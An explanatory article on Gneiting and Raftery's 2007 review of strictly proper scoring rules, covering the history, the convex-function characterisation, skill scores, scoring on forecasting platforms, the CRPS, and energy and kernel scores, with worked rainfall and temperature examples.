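# Gneiting and Raftery's "Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation" (2007)

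## What is a strictly proper scoring rule, and why is this paper the standard reference?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. If a weather service announces a 70 percent chance of rain, for example, the rule assigns a score based on that forecast and whether it rained. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster cannot do better, on average, by announcing a probability she does not believe; some rules lack this property. The usual reference for the theory is *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (2007), a twenty-page review article by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, two statisticians at the University of Washington. Their department had released two earlier versions under the same title as technical reports (Gneiting and Raftery 2004, 2005).

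### Calibration and sharpness

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, such as 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, or a bell curve for tomorrow's highest temperature instead of a single number like 23 degrees. Such forecasts are hard to judge because only one outcome occurs, and a dry day doesn't prove a 0.7 forecast of rain wrong.

Over many forecasts, though, we can assess calibration and sharpness. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so that rain falls on about 70 percent of the days for which the forecaster said 70 percent. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early example of poor calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In his table of 85 rain forecasts, it rained in only about half of the cases to which the forecasters had given a probability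 of 0.8 or more. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

A forecaster can be calibrated and still of little use. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed this in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and quoted the distribution the outcome was drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and quoted the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both passed the standard check of calibration, which is whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecast distributions. Two other forecasters also passed, even though the simulation had built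 biases into their forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues describe the goal as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. A proper scoring rule takes account of both in one number, so it is useful for ranking forecasters.

### The definition, and a rainy day

Gneiting and Raftery write S(P, x) for the reward a forecaster gets when she has quoted the distribution P and the outcome x occurs. Higher is better. They write S(P, Q) for the average reward from quoting P when the outcomes really follow Q. A scoring rule is proper if

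S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Read Q as what the forecaster believes and P as what she announces. Propriety then means that no other announcement has a higher expected score than her true belief, and strict propriety means that every other announcement has a lower one. "All P and Q" refers to some stated class of distributions, and a rule can be strictly proper for one class and merely proper for a wider one.

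Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7. The most natural rule is probably the linear score, which equals the probability she gave to what happened. If she quotes 0.7, she scores 0.7 on wet days and 0.3 on dry ones, for an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she quotes 1, she scores 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, for an average of 0.70, so she expects a higher score if she exaggerates.

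If she quotes a probability p of rain, the two-outcome Brier score gives her −2(1 − p)² if it rains and −2p² if it does not. Her average score is now −0.42 if she honestly quotes 0.7 and −0.60 if she says rain is certain. Quoting p gives an average of −0.42 − 2(p − 0.7)², so any departure from 0.7 lowers her average score by twice the square of that departure. Theorists call this expected loss the divergence between the quote and the truth.

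A third rule, the zero-one score, shows why the word "strictly" is needed. It gives a forecaster 1 if the outcome she called most likely happens and 0 if it does not. If she rates several outcomes as equally most likely, it splits the 1 evenly among them.

| Quoted probability of rain | Linear score | Brier score | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (her belief) | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.70 |
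| 0.8 | 0.62 | −0.44 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.60 | 0.70 |

Under the zero-one score, a forecaster can't improve her expected score by misreporting her belief, so the rule is proper. But it isn't strictly proper, because if she believes an event has probability 0.7, she expects the same score from reporting any probability above one half, including 1.

Proper scores matter even when the forecaster is a computer model, which does not shade its forecasts to get a better score. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Scoring probabilistic forecasts*, argued that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone hopes to influence the forecaster. For example, suppose the two quotes in the table came from two models, one that always gives the correct 0.7 and one that always gives 1. The linear score would rank the wrong model first, however much data was collected.

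Sign conventions differ between papers. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, observe that most of the more recent literature treats a score as a penalty, so lower is better and the inequality is reversed. Gneiting has used both conventions, and treated scores as penalties in workshop slides from 2004.

### Scoring rules before 2007

The problem came from weather forecasting, where Brier complained that a forecaster facing a scoring system may resort to "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will be. He proposed asking for probabilities and penalising the squared distance between forecast and outcome, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). In his example of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions and the forecaster's penalty was 0.19.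 Someone who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by giving a 0.3 chance of rain every time, for a penalty of 0.42. Giving 0.2 every time would have raised the penalty to 0.44.

In his 1950 paper, Brier derived only that the best constant forecast under the quadratic score equals the observed frequency. Beyond that, he relied on forecasters learning from experience that false certainty does not improve their scores. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore slightly overstate his result when they credit him with showing that the quadratic score induces honest forecasts.

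Two years later I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of propriety back at least to him. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, first stated the concept clearly in its present form in 1956. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) described the problem of choosing a rule for paying a weatherman, based on the probabilities he assigned and the weather that occurred, so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities. McCarthy's 1956 paper gave a general description of all the rules that do this when the number of possible outcomes is finite. In the letter, McCarthy wrote that he "never understood exactly what was at issue" in an error that the mathematician Gleason had found in the case of two possible weathers.

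The word "proper" seems to come from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, in 1968. In 1971, Leonard Savage made such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability and gave a representation of them. In the same year, Hendrickson and Buehler extended McCarthy's result to probability densities on the real line. In *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), Matheson and Winkler noted that earlier work had mostly dealt with discrete distributions, and developed families of rules for continuous ones, which are needed for quantities such as temperature or rainfall. These rules included the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast's cumulative distribution function with the observed value.

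By the early 2000s, there was a rigorous theory for some kinds of outcome and an informal one for others, but no single theorem covered yes-or-no events, numbers, wind directions and vectors of several quantities. The treatment of continuous quantities had advanced little since 1976. In 2004 the meteorologist John Bremnes described the literature on it as sparse, and Gneiting and Raftery set out to address that gap. People mostly lacked closed formulas for the CRPS and used numerical integration instead.

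### From technical report to journal

The first version of the paper, from September 2004, already had the central theorem, which derives proper scoring rules from convex functions. It also included a score for prediction intervals and the energy score, which generalises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to several quantities at once. It proposed fitting models by maximising a proper score, and its case study of weather forecasts in the Pacific Northwest showed how appealing but improper scores can mislead.

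By November 2005 the report had grown to 38 pages. Gneiting and Raftery now restricted the theorem to what they call regular scoring rules, those whose expected scores are finite except that a wrong forecast may earn minus infinity. They added sections on the link to entropy and information, on scores built from a broad class of distance-like functions, and on skill scores. In the 2004 abstract they had described the work as a characterisation of strictly proper scoring rules, but in 2005 they described it as a review and development of the theory. The article was published as a review in March 2007, in volume 102 of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, pages 359 to 378.

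Dawid (2007) also developed a general theory in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, which went online in December 2006. He started from an arbitrary decision problem and built from it a proper scoring rule, an entropy function and a divergence. Gneiting and Raftery's article stands out more for its breadth, since it combines the theorem, a catalogue of scores to use and a worked example of why to avoid improper ones.

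### Skill scores

Raw scores are only comparable across the same set of forecasts. Some places and seasons are harder to predict than others, and a forecaster in an easy climate will look good for no merit of her own. Meteorologists therefore like to report a skill score:

skill = (forecaster's average − reference average) / (perfect average − reference average).

The reference is typically a climatological forecast. For the highest temperature in Seattle on July 4, it might be a smoothed record of the highs on that date in past years. A perfect forecast has skill 1, the reference has skill 0, and a negative value means that the forecaster did worse than the reference.

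Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores of this form are generally improper even when the score inside them is proper. The reference's score depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others. Suppose the reference forecast in the rainy-day example is 0.4, which scores −0.72 if it rains and −0.32 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and says so has skill 1 − 0.18/0.72 = 0.75 on a wet day and 1 − 0.98/0.32 = −2.06 on a dry one, which averages to −0.09 under her own belief. If she quotes 0.5 instead, her expected skill rises to +0.05, because her penalty on dry days is divided by a smaller number and so counts for more.

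The effect is large for a single forecast. Over many independent forecasts, the reference's average score becomes nearly constant, and dividing by a constant keeps a score proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. Mason claimed in 2004 that the Brier skill score is proper outright, but Gneiting and Raftery consider the approximations behind that claim unjustified. Subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem, because the forecaster cannot change the amount subtracted.

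### Standing and use

In their review of the field, Waghmare and Ziegel call the 2007 article influential and treat its theorem as the complete characterisation for general outcome spaces, the last step in a line of work from McCarthy through Hendrickson and Buehler. The article is also still used in teaching. In *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) describes the theory sections of his course notes as mostly inspired by it. Requiring scores to be proper has meanwhile become close to a default, and *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software package, describes the requirement as "widely accepted".

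Public forecasting platforms also use proper scoring rules. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open evaluates its users with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score. Metaculus says it chose the logarithmic score for its greater sensitivity to probabilities below 10 percent or above 90 percent, because unlikely but consequential events are among the things it most wants to forecast. It doesn't show users the raw logarithmic score. Since late 2023, according to its *Scores FAQ*, it has shown them a Baseline score, which compares their logarithmic score with that of a forecast giving every outcome the same probability, and a Peer score, which is their average lead over everyone else on the question. Both are calculated by subtraction and rescaling by fixed amounts, so both remain proper. Good Judgment Open also compares users' scores with the community's average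 Brier score, according to *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum.

A contest can be improper even if it scores each question with a proper rule. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed Peer scores, and squaring gives forecasters a reason to gamble. Metaculus therefore calls the scheme "essentially proper", and only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

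The timing of a question's close can distort incentives more. Platforms average a forecaster's score over the days a question is open, and a question such as "Will someone land on the Moon before 2030?" closes early only if the answer is yes. In a two-day version where the event has a 30 percent chance on each day if it has not already happened, the true probability at the start is 0.51. If the platform averages only over the days before the question closes, the first day's forecast counts in full if the event happens that day and by half otherwise, so the quote with the best expected Brier score is about 0.62. Metaculus prevents this by counting the remaining days as zeros. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) contains a proof that the rule then used by Good Judgment Open and some sister platforms was not proper. In some cases, the rule gave forecasters a large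 incentive to quote far too high a probability. The paper also describes how a forecaster can improve her standing relative to the crowd by opening puppet accounts and having them forecast badly.

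## How do convex functions generate every proper scoring rule?

Take a yes-or-no event such as rain, and draw a convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1. Convex means that the curve never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. A forecaster who quotes the probability p picks out the tangent line to the curve at p. The height of that line at 1 is her reward if it rains:

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

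The height of the same line at 0 is her reward if it stays dry:

S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p)

Here G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. If she believes that rain has probability q and quotes p, her expected score is q times the first reward plus 1 − q times the second. This equals G(p) + (q − p)G′(p), which is the height at q of the line tangent to the curve at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so her expected score can't exceed G(q). If she quotes q, her expected score is exactly G(q), so she can't do better with any other quote.

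The convex curve G(p) = −2p(1 − p) gives the Brier score. It is 0 at both ends and −0.5 in the middle, with slope 4p − 2. Putting these into the two formulas gives −2(1 − p)² for rain and −2p² for no rain, the rewards in the rainy-day example. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.7 but quotes 0.9. The tangent at 0.9 has height −0.18 and slope 1.6, so at 0.7 its height is −0.18 − 0.2 × 1.6 = −0.50. The curve is at −0.42, so the misquote lowers her expected reward by 0.08.

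The same picture shows why the linear score, which equals the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is improper. An honest forecaster with belief q expects a score of q² + (1 − q)², which is also a convex curve. But the line for a quote of 0.7 rises from 0.3 at q = 0 to 0.7 at q = 1, so its slope is 0.4, while the tangent to the curve at 0.7 has slope 0.8. The line therefore cuts through the curve and lies above it between 0.5 and 0.7. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects 0.52 if she quotes 0.6 and 0.54 if she quotes 0.7.

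### The general theorem

For other kinds of outcome, G assigns a number to each distribution in some convex class, meaning a class that contains every mixture of its members. In place of the tangent line there is a subtangent, a function G*(P, x) of the outcome x. Write E_Q for an average over outcomes drawn from Q. Then G* is a subtangent of G at P if

G(Q) ≥ G(P) + E_Q[G*(P, X)] − E_P[G*(P, X)] for all Q in the class.

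The right-hand side is linear in Q, equals G at P and never exceeds G elsewhere, like a tangent line. The definition also covers corners, where any line that passes through the corner and stays below the curve qualifies.

Gneiting and Raftery proved that a regular scoring rule is proper if and only if it has the form

S(P, x) = G(P) + G*(P, x) − E_P[G*(P, X)]

for some convex function G with finite values, where G* is a subtangent of G at P. It is strictly proper if and only if it has this form for a strictly convex G, one with no straight stretches.

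Regularity, as before, requires finite expected scores, except that S(P, Q) may be minus infinity when P differs from Q. This exception allows the logarithmic score, which is minus infinity when an event the forecaster called impossible happens. Allowing plus infinity as well would be a problem because, as Waggoner (2021) points out in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, a forecast that could score plus infinity on some outcome would be optimal for anyone who thought that outcome possible at all.

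Suppose first that a rule has the stated form. Its average over outcomes drawn from Q is the right-hand side of the subtangent inequality, so S(P, Q) ≤ G(Q). When P = Q, the last two terms of this average cancel, leaving S(Q, Q) = G(Q). Therefore S(P, Q) ≤ S(Q, Q), so the rule is proper.

Conversely, every regular proper rule S comes from a convex function, G(Q) = S(Q, Q), which is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true distribution is Q. Because S is proper, G(Q) is the highest value of S(P, Q) over all quotes P. For any fixed P, S(P, Q) is linear in Q because it is an average of rewards under Q. G is therefore the pointwise maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. Setting G*(P, x) = S(P, x) gives a subtangent, because the subtangent inequality then reduces to G(Q) ≥ S(P, Q), which is true for any proper rule. Putting this G* into the formula gives back S(P, x).

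The rule is strictly proper exactly when no subtangent touches G at two distributions. If the subtangent at P also touches G at Q, a forecaster who believes Q expects the same score from quoting P as from quoting Q. G is then straight between P and Q, because convexity keeps it at or below the line joining those two points and the subtangent keeps it at or above that line. Conversely, if G is straight between two distributions, a subtangent at their midpoint touches G along the whole segment, so a forecaster who believes either one expects the same score from quoting the midpoint as from quoting honestly.

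### Entropy functions and divergences

Gneiting and Raftery call G the entropy function. It gives the expected score of a forecaster who states the true distribution. Because G is convex, information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score. Suppose a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.7 is about to see a satellite image that will move her to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. Under the Brier score, she expects −0.42 without the image and −0.34 with it, the average of −0.18 and −0.50.

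In the penalty convention, the entropy function becomes concave, and the lines lie above it. For the logarithmic score, this function is the entropy that Claude Shannon introduced in information theory.

In this notation, the divergence between a quote P and the truth Q is

d(P, Q) = S(Q, Q) − S(P, Q).

In the drawing, it is the vertical gap at Q between the curve and the tangent at P. When there are finitely many outcomes and G is smooth, this gap is a Bregman divergence, a quantity also used in optimisation and machine learning. It behaves somewhat like a squared distance but usually isn't symmetric, so quoting P when the truth is Q can lose more expected score than quoting Q when the truth is P. Savage showed that, for yes-or-no events, the only symmetric divergences that proper scores can produce are multiples of (p − q)², as with the Brier score.

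Many familiar measures of the difference between distributions don't come from any proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only φ-divergence that does. This large family also includes the Hellinger and total variation distances.

Two scores have the same divergence if they differ by an amount that depends only on the outcome. Adding such an amount to the reward changes G by a linear function, which leaves the gap between curve and tangent unchanged. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant multiplies the divergence by the same constant. Dawid treats scores that differ only in these two ways as equivalent.

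### Scores for several categories

With m possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_m), and the theorem takes a form that goes back to McCarthy and Savage:

S(p, i) = G(p) + G′ᵢ(p) − Σ pⱼG′ⱼ(p).

Here i is the outcome that happened, G′ⱼ is the slope of G in the direction of pⱼ, and sums run over j from 1 to m. Choosing a convex G and computing its slopes gives a score.

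The Brier score comes from G(p) = Σpⱼ² − 1. The slopes are 2pⱼ, so the last sum is 2Σpⱼ² and the reward is 2pᵢ − Σpⱼ² − 1. This equals minus the squared distance between the forecast and a list with 1 for the actual outcome and 0 elsewhere.

The logarithmic score comes from G(p) = Σpⱼ log pⱼ, the negative Shannon entropy. The slopes are log pⱼ + 1 and the last sum is G(p) + 1, so everything cancels except log pᵢ.

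The spherical score uses the length of the forecast vector, G(p) = ‖p‖ = √(Σpⱼ²). The slopes are pⱼ/‖p‖, so the last sum is ‖p‖, which cancels G(p) and leaves pᵢ/‖p‖. This is the linear score, the probability given to what happened, divided by the length of the forecast. The division removes the gain from exaggeration.

| Score | Entropy function G(p) | Reward S(p, i) | Divergence d(p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
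| Brier | Σpⱼ² − 1 | 2pᵢ − Σpⱼ² − 1 | Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ)² |
| Logarithmic | Σpⱼ log pⱼ | log pᵢ | Σqⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ) |
| Spherical | ‖p‖ | pᵢ/‖p‖ | ‖q‖ − Σpⱼqⱼ/‖p‖ |

The logarithmic score's divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The spherical score's divergence is ‖q‖ − p·q/‖p‖, which equals ‖q‖(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two forecasts as vectors. In the 2005 version of their paper, Gneiting and Raftery put ‖q‖ in the denominator instead of ‖p‖, but the resulting expression can be negative, and the divergence of a proper score never is.

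The three scores can disagree about which mistake is worse. Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If she quotes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, her expected loss is 0.06 under the Brier score, 0.092 under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) and 0.031 under the spherical score. If she quotes 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the Brier loss is again 0.06 and the spherical loss rises only to 0.034, but the logarithmic loss is infinite because she has ruled out rain while believing it has a 20 percent chance.

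The spherical score is one of the pseudospherical scores, which replace the squares in ‖p‖ with αth powers and the square root with an αth root, where α > 1. As α decreases to 1, these scores, suitably rescaled, approach the logarithmic score.

All three scores carry over to forecasts in the form of a probability density p(x), with integrals in place of sums:

- The quadratic score, the density version of Brier's, is 2p(x) − ∫p(y)² dy, with divergence ∫(p(y) − q(y))² dy.
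- The logarithmic score is log p(x), and its divergence is again Kullback–Leibler.
- The spherical score is p(x) divided by the square root of ∫p(y)² dy.

The quadratic and spherical scores require ∫p(y)² dy to be finite.

### A curve with a corner

The zero-one score has the entropy function G(p) = max pⱼ, the probability of the outcome that the forecaster calls most likely. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, its graph is a V with its corner at one half. The line along the right arm has height 1 at probability 1 and height 0 at probability 0, so every quote above one half earns the same rewards, 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. This is why the score isn't strictly proper. Quoting on the wrong side of one half does lower the expected score. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and quotes 0.4 expects 0.3 instead of 0.7.

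At the corner, many lines pass through the point without rising above the V. The zero-one score uses the horizontal one, because it splits the reward evenly when the forecaster quotes one half. A rule that treated a quote of one half as a forecast of rain would use the line along the right arm, and would be just as proper. G therefore determines the score completely only where it is differentiable, since it has just one tangent there.

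### Scores as mixtures of decisions

For yes-or-no events, a 1989 theorem by Schervish helps interpret the choice of G. Suppose someone can protect herself against rain at a cost of c, and will lose 1 if it rains and she is unprotected. She should buy protection if the chance of rain is above c, her cost-loss ratio. If she relies on a forecast p, she can make two mistakes. If p is at or below c and it rains, she loses 1 instead of paying c, so the mistake costs her 1 − c. If p is above c and it stays dry, she wastes c.

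Charging the forecaster for these mistakes gives a proper score, though a crude one, since it depends only on which side of c the forecast falls. Under mild continuity conditions, every regular proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mix of such charges over all values of c:

S(p, 1) = S(1, 1) − ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, with c running from p to 1

S(p, 0) = S(0, 0) − ∫ c w(c) dc, with c running from 0 to p

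When G is smooth, the weight w(c) is its second derivative G″(c), which measures how sharply the curve bends. This follows from the tangent formulas, since the derivative of G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) is (1 − p)G″(p). In the 2005 version, Gneiting and Raftery give the weight as −G″ and the Brier entropy as 2p(1 − p). Those signs fit the penalty convention, but the paper's formulas and its logarithmic example require a convex G and a weight of +G″.

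The Brier score has G″ = 4 everywhere, so it weights all cost-loss ratios c equally. This gives another way to show that quoting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.08. The misquote changes the user's decision only when c is between 0.7 and 0.9. She then buys protection for c when her expected loss is only 0.7, so she overpays by c − 0.7. Integrating 4(c − 0.7) over that range gives 0.08.

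For the logarithmic score, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). It equals the Brier weight of 4 at c = 0.5 but rises to about 101 at c = 0.01. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.50 but quotes 0.51 therefore expects to lose about 0.0002 under either score. If she believes it is 0.01 but quotes 0.02, her expected loss is still 0.0002 under the Brier score but about 0.0031 under the logarithmic score. The zero-one score puts all its weight on c = 0.5.

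A score in this family is strictly proper if every interval of cost-loss ratios, however short, has some weight. If an interval had no weight, any two quoted probabilities inside it would earn the same rewards, because they would lead to different decisions only at ratios that don't affect the score. The weights needn't be symmetric around one half. Winkler argued in the 1990s that symmetric scores do not always reward skill appropriately, and an asymmetric G gives an asymmetric score that is still proper.

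Dawid's construction extends the idea to decisions of any kind. It scores a forecaster by how well the action that is best under her quoted distribution turns out. An honest quote leads to the action that is best according to her own beliefs, so she has no reason to misreport them.

### What the theorem added, and what came later

McCarthy stated in 1956 that any convex function of a set of probabilities generates a proper scoring rule, but he left out the proofs, saying only that the derivative "has to be taken in a suitable generalized sense." Savage proved a version for finite rewards, which deliberately excluded the logarithmic score, and called his formula for yes-or-no events "figurative."

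Hendrickson and Buehler did allow the logarithmic score, using a slightly different representation. They extended G from distributions to all their positive multiples, so that doubling every pⱼ doubles G. The rewards are then the slopes of G. This answered Marschak's 1959 objection that the slope of Σpⱼ log pⱼ is log pᵢ + 1, not log pᵢ. The extended function Σpⱼ log(pⱼ/Σpₖ) has slope log pᵢ when the probabilities sum to 1.

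Gneiting and Raftery's theorem covers any kind of outcome and allows rewards of minus infinity, so it doesn't require this extension. They describe it as more general and considerably simpler than the earlier results. They also made Savage's representation rigorous. Schervish had suggested that his own theorem was more general than Savage's, but the rigorous version of Savage's covers more scores because it doesn't require the continuity conditions.

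The theorem assumes that the class of possible forecasts is convex, but many useful classes are not. For example, a mixture of two normal distributions is generally not normal. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, proved that any score that is proper for a non-convex class extends to one that is proper for all mixtures of its members. A client who knows that a forecaster's belief is normal therefore has no additional scores to choose from. The extension exists because the expected score of each allowed quote is linear in the true distribution, so it is already defined at every mixture, and the pointwise supremum of these linear functions is a convex G. Similarly, if people only hold beliefs in steps of 0.01, the possible scores are the same as if they could hold any belief.

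Frongillo and Kash also showed that, on a convex class, if a score gives no incentive for small misreports, it gives none for large ones. Their theorem also covers some problems outside forecasting, such as designing an auction in which bidders reveal what an item is worth to them. In that problem, G is the bidder's expected gain from honesty.

The theorem describes what a proper score must look like, but it doesn't guarantee that a given convex G has a subtangent everywhere, a gap that Waggoner addressed. The difficulty arises at the edge, where some probabilities are 0 and G can have an infinite slope or a jump. In one of Waggoner's examples, a forecaster gets one point for each outcome she declares impossible, and minus infinity if one of those outcomes happens. This rule is proper, but its G is 0 for every forecast that rules nothing out and jumps up when a probability reaches 0.

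Waggoner proved that when there are finitely many outcomes and all forecasts are allowed, every convex function G yields at least one score, and every score it yields is proper. If G is strictly convex, the scores are strictly proper for any choice of subtangents. Gneiting and Raftery had asserted much of this without a full proof, and Waggoner says experts probably knew it. The result changes when forecasters may report only some distributions, because a bad choice of subtangents can then produce rewards of plus infinity.

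Every density on the whole real line is at the edge of the set of densities, because an arbitrarily small change can make it negative far out in the tail, where it was already tiny. The entropy function of the logarithmic score is undefined for negative values, so it has no derivative in the ordinary sense, and it isn't obvious that the logarithmic score is the only score with this entropy function. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules*, Ovcharov (2015) used derivatives in only those directions that keep the density positive. Ovcharov showed that, for a broad class of continuous, positive densities, the logarithmic score is the only score that has this entropy function and a finite expected value under every density in the class. The entropy function of the quadratic score has an ordinary derivative, because ∫p(y)² dy is still defined when p is negative in places.

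## How does the paper score forecasts of numbers, quantiles and intervals?

Scores for probability densities don't suit every forecast of a number. A rainfall forecast usually gives a positive probability to exactly zero rain, so an ordinary density can't describe it. Density scores also don't reward a forecast for putting probability close to the value that occurs. For example, one forecaster might say that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 22 degrees, and another might say the same of the range from 30 to 32. If the high is 23, both forecasts gave it a density of zero, and they get the same quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores.

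Gneiting and Raftery mention another problem. When the outcome can take only certain values, such as whole numbers, a forecaster can raise her logarithmic score by placing tall, narrow spikes of density on those values. The problem came up in April 2005 in a contest called the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS avoids these problems by using the cumulative distribution function F(y), which is the probability that the outcome is at or below y. As a penalty, it is

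CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold y, F(y) is a forecast for a yes-or-no event, and the squared term is half the two-outcome Brier penalty for that forecast. The CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery define it as a reward, with a minus sign in front.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of no rain and a 40 percent chance of exactly 10 mm. F is then 0.6 between 0 and 10 mm, and 1 from 10 mm up. If it stays dry, her penalty is 0.4² × 10 = 1.6. If 10 mm falls, it is 0.6² × 10 = 3.6. Each millimetre beyond 10 adds 1, so the penalty is 5.6 if 12 mm falls and 23.6 if 30 mm falls. She gave neither amount any probability, but her penalty is much smaller for 12 mm.

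The penalty also has a second form, which is often easier to compute:

CRPS(F, x) = E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. Subtracting the second term, which is half the average distance between two draws, allows for the spread of the forecast. In the rain example with an outcome of 12 mm, the first term is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8. Two draws differ by 10 mm with probability 0.48, so the second term is 0.5 × 0.48 × 10 = 2.4 and the penalty is again 5.6. The two temperature forecasters get penalties of 1.67 and 7.67 degrees.

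If the forecast is a single number, the allowance is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. This lets meteorologists compare probabilistic forecasts directly with single-number forecasts, in the units of the quantity being forecast.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the second form leads to a closed formula. With z = (x − μ)/σ, the penalty is

σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

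where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A standard normal forecast therefore costs 0.23 if the outcome is 0 and 1.45 if it is 2. Where no formula exists, a computer can estimate both terms from random draws. Weather services often already have something like these draws in the form of an ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting conditions.

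Without the allowance, a forecaster would do best to claim certainty. If she believes the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, the average distance term is 1.13 when she quotes that distribution, but only 0.80 when she says the outcome will be exactly 0. The allowance reduces the average penalty for the honest forecast to 0.56 and leaves the other at 0.80, so the honest forecast now has the lower penalty.

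Statisticians had been comparing models with the predictive model choice criterion, a penalty that lacks such an allowance. It adds the forecast variance to the squared error of the forecast mean, which equals E(X − x)². Gneiting and Raftery showed that it is improper. In the standard normal example, forecasting the true distribution gives an average penalty of 2, while forecasting 0 with certainty gives 1.

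The CRPS is proper for all distributions on the real line and strictly proper for those with a finite mean. Its divergence is the integral of the squared difference between the cumulative distribution functions of the forecast and the true distribution. Matheson and Winkler's construction also allows unequal weights on the thresholds, so a flood agency could give more weight to heavy rainfall and still have a proper score.

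### The energy score and other kernel scores

Many forecasts concern several quantities at once, such as the wind speeds at five sites. For these, Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score, which replaces the absolute difference in the second form of the CRPS with a power of the ordinary straight-line distance between vectors. As a penalty, it is

ES(P, x) = E‖X − x‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β, with 0 < β < 2.

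With one quantity and β = 1, this score is the CRPS. It is strictly proper for distributions under which the average of ‖X‖^β is finite. At β = 2 it would reduce to the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean, which is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends on the forecast only through its mean. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) calls β = 1 the usual choice and cites advice to use smaller values for heavy-tailed data so that the averages are finite.

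Both scores are examples of a more general construction. Take any function g(x, x′) that measures how far apart two outcomes are, and use the penalty E g(X, x) − ½E g(X, X′). Gneiting and Raftery proved that this is proper if g is continuous, nonnegative and negative definite. A symmetric function g is negative definite if, for any outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and any weights a₁, …, aₙ that sum to zero, the sum of all the terms aᵢaⱼg(xᵢ, xⱼ) is at most zero. The expected loss from quoting P when the truth is Q is

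E g(X, Y) − ½E g(X, X′) − ½E g(Y, Y′),

with X and X′ drawn from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. This is minus one half of the same kind of sum, with the differences between P and Q as the weights. These differences sum to zero, so the loss can't be negative.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that "kernel score" is now the established name for scores of this kind. For yes-or-no events, setting g to 2 when the outcomes differ and 0 when they agree gives the Brier score. Angular distance on a circle gives a score for wind directions. However, measuring the distance between two vectors by their largest difference in any one coordinate gives a proper score for two quantities but an improper one for three or more.

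### Does the energy score notice wrong correlations?

Even under a strictly proper score, a wrong forecast may have an expected score very close to the best possible. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, found that this happens when a forecaster gets the correlations wrong. They considered two normal quantities that are always equal, and so perfectly correlated. A forecaster who gets the means and variances right but treats the quantities as independent has an expected penalty only 7.4 percent higher than that of a perfect forecaster. With more quantities this figure rises, but it stays below 15 percent. A less extreme error, such as quoting a correlation of 0.4 between two quantities when the true value is 0.8, raises the expected penalty by less than 2 percent.

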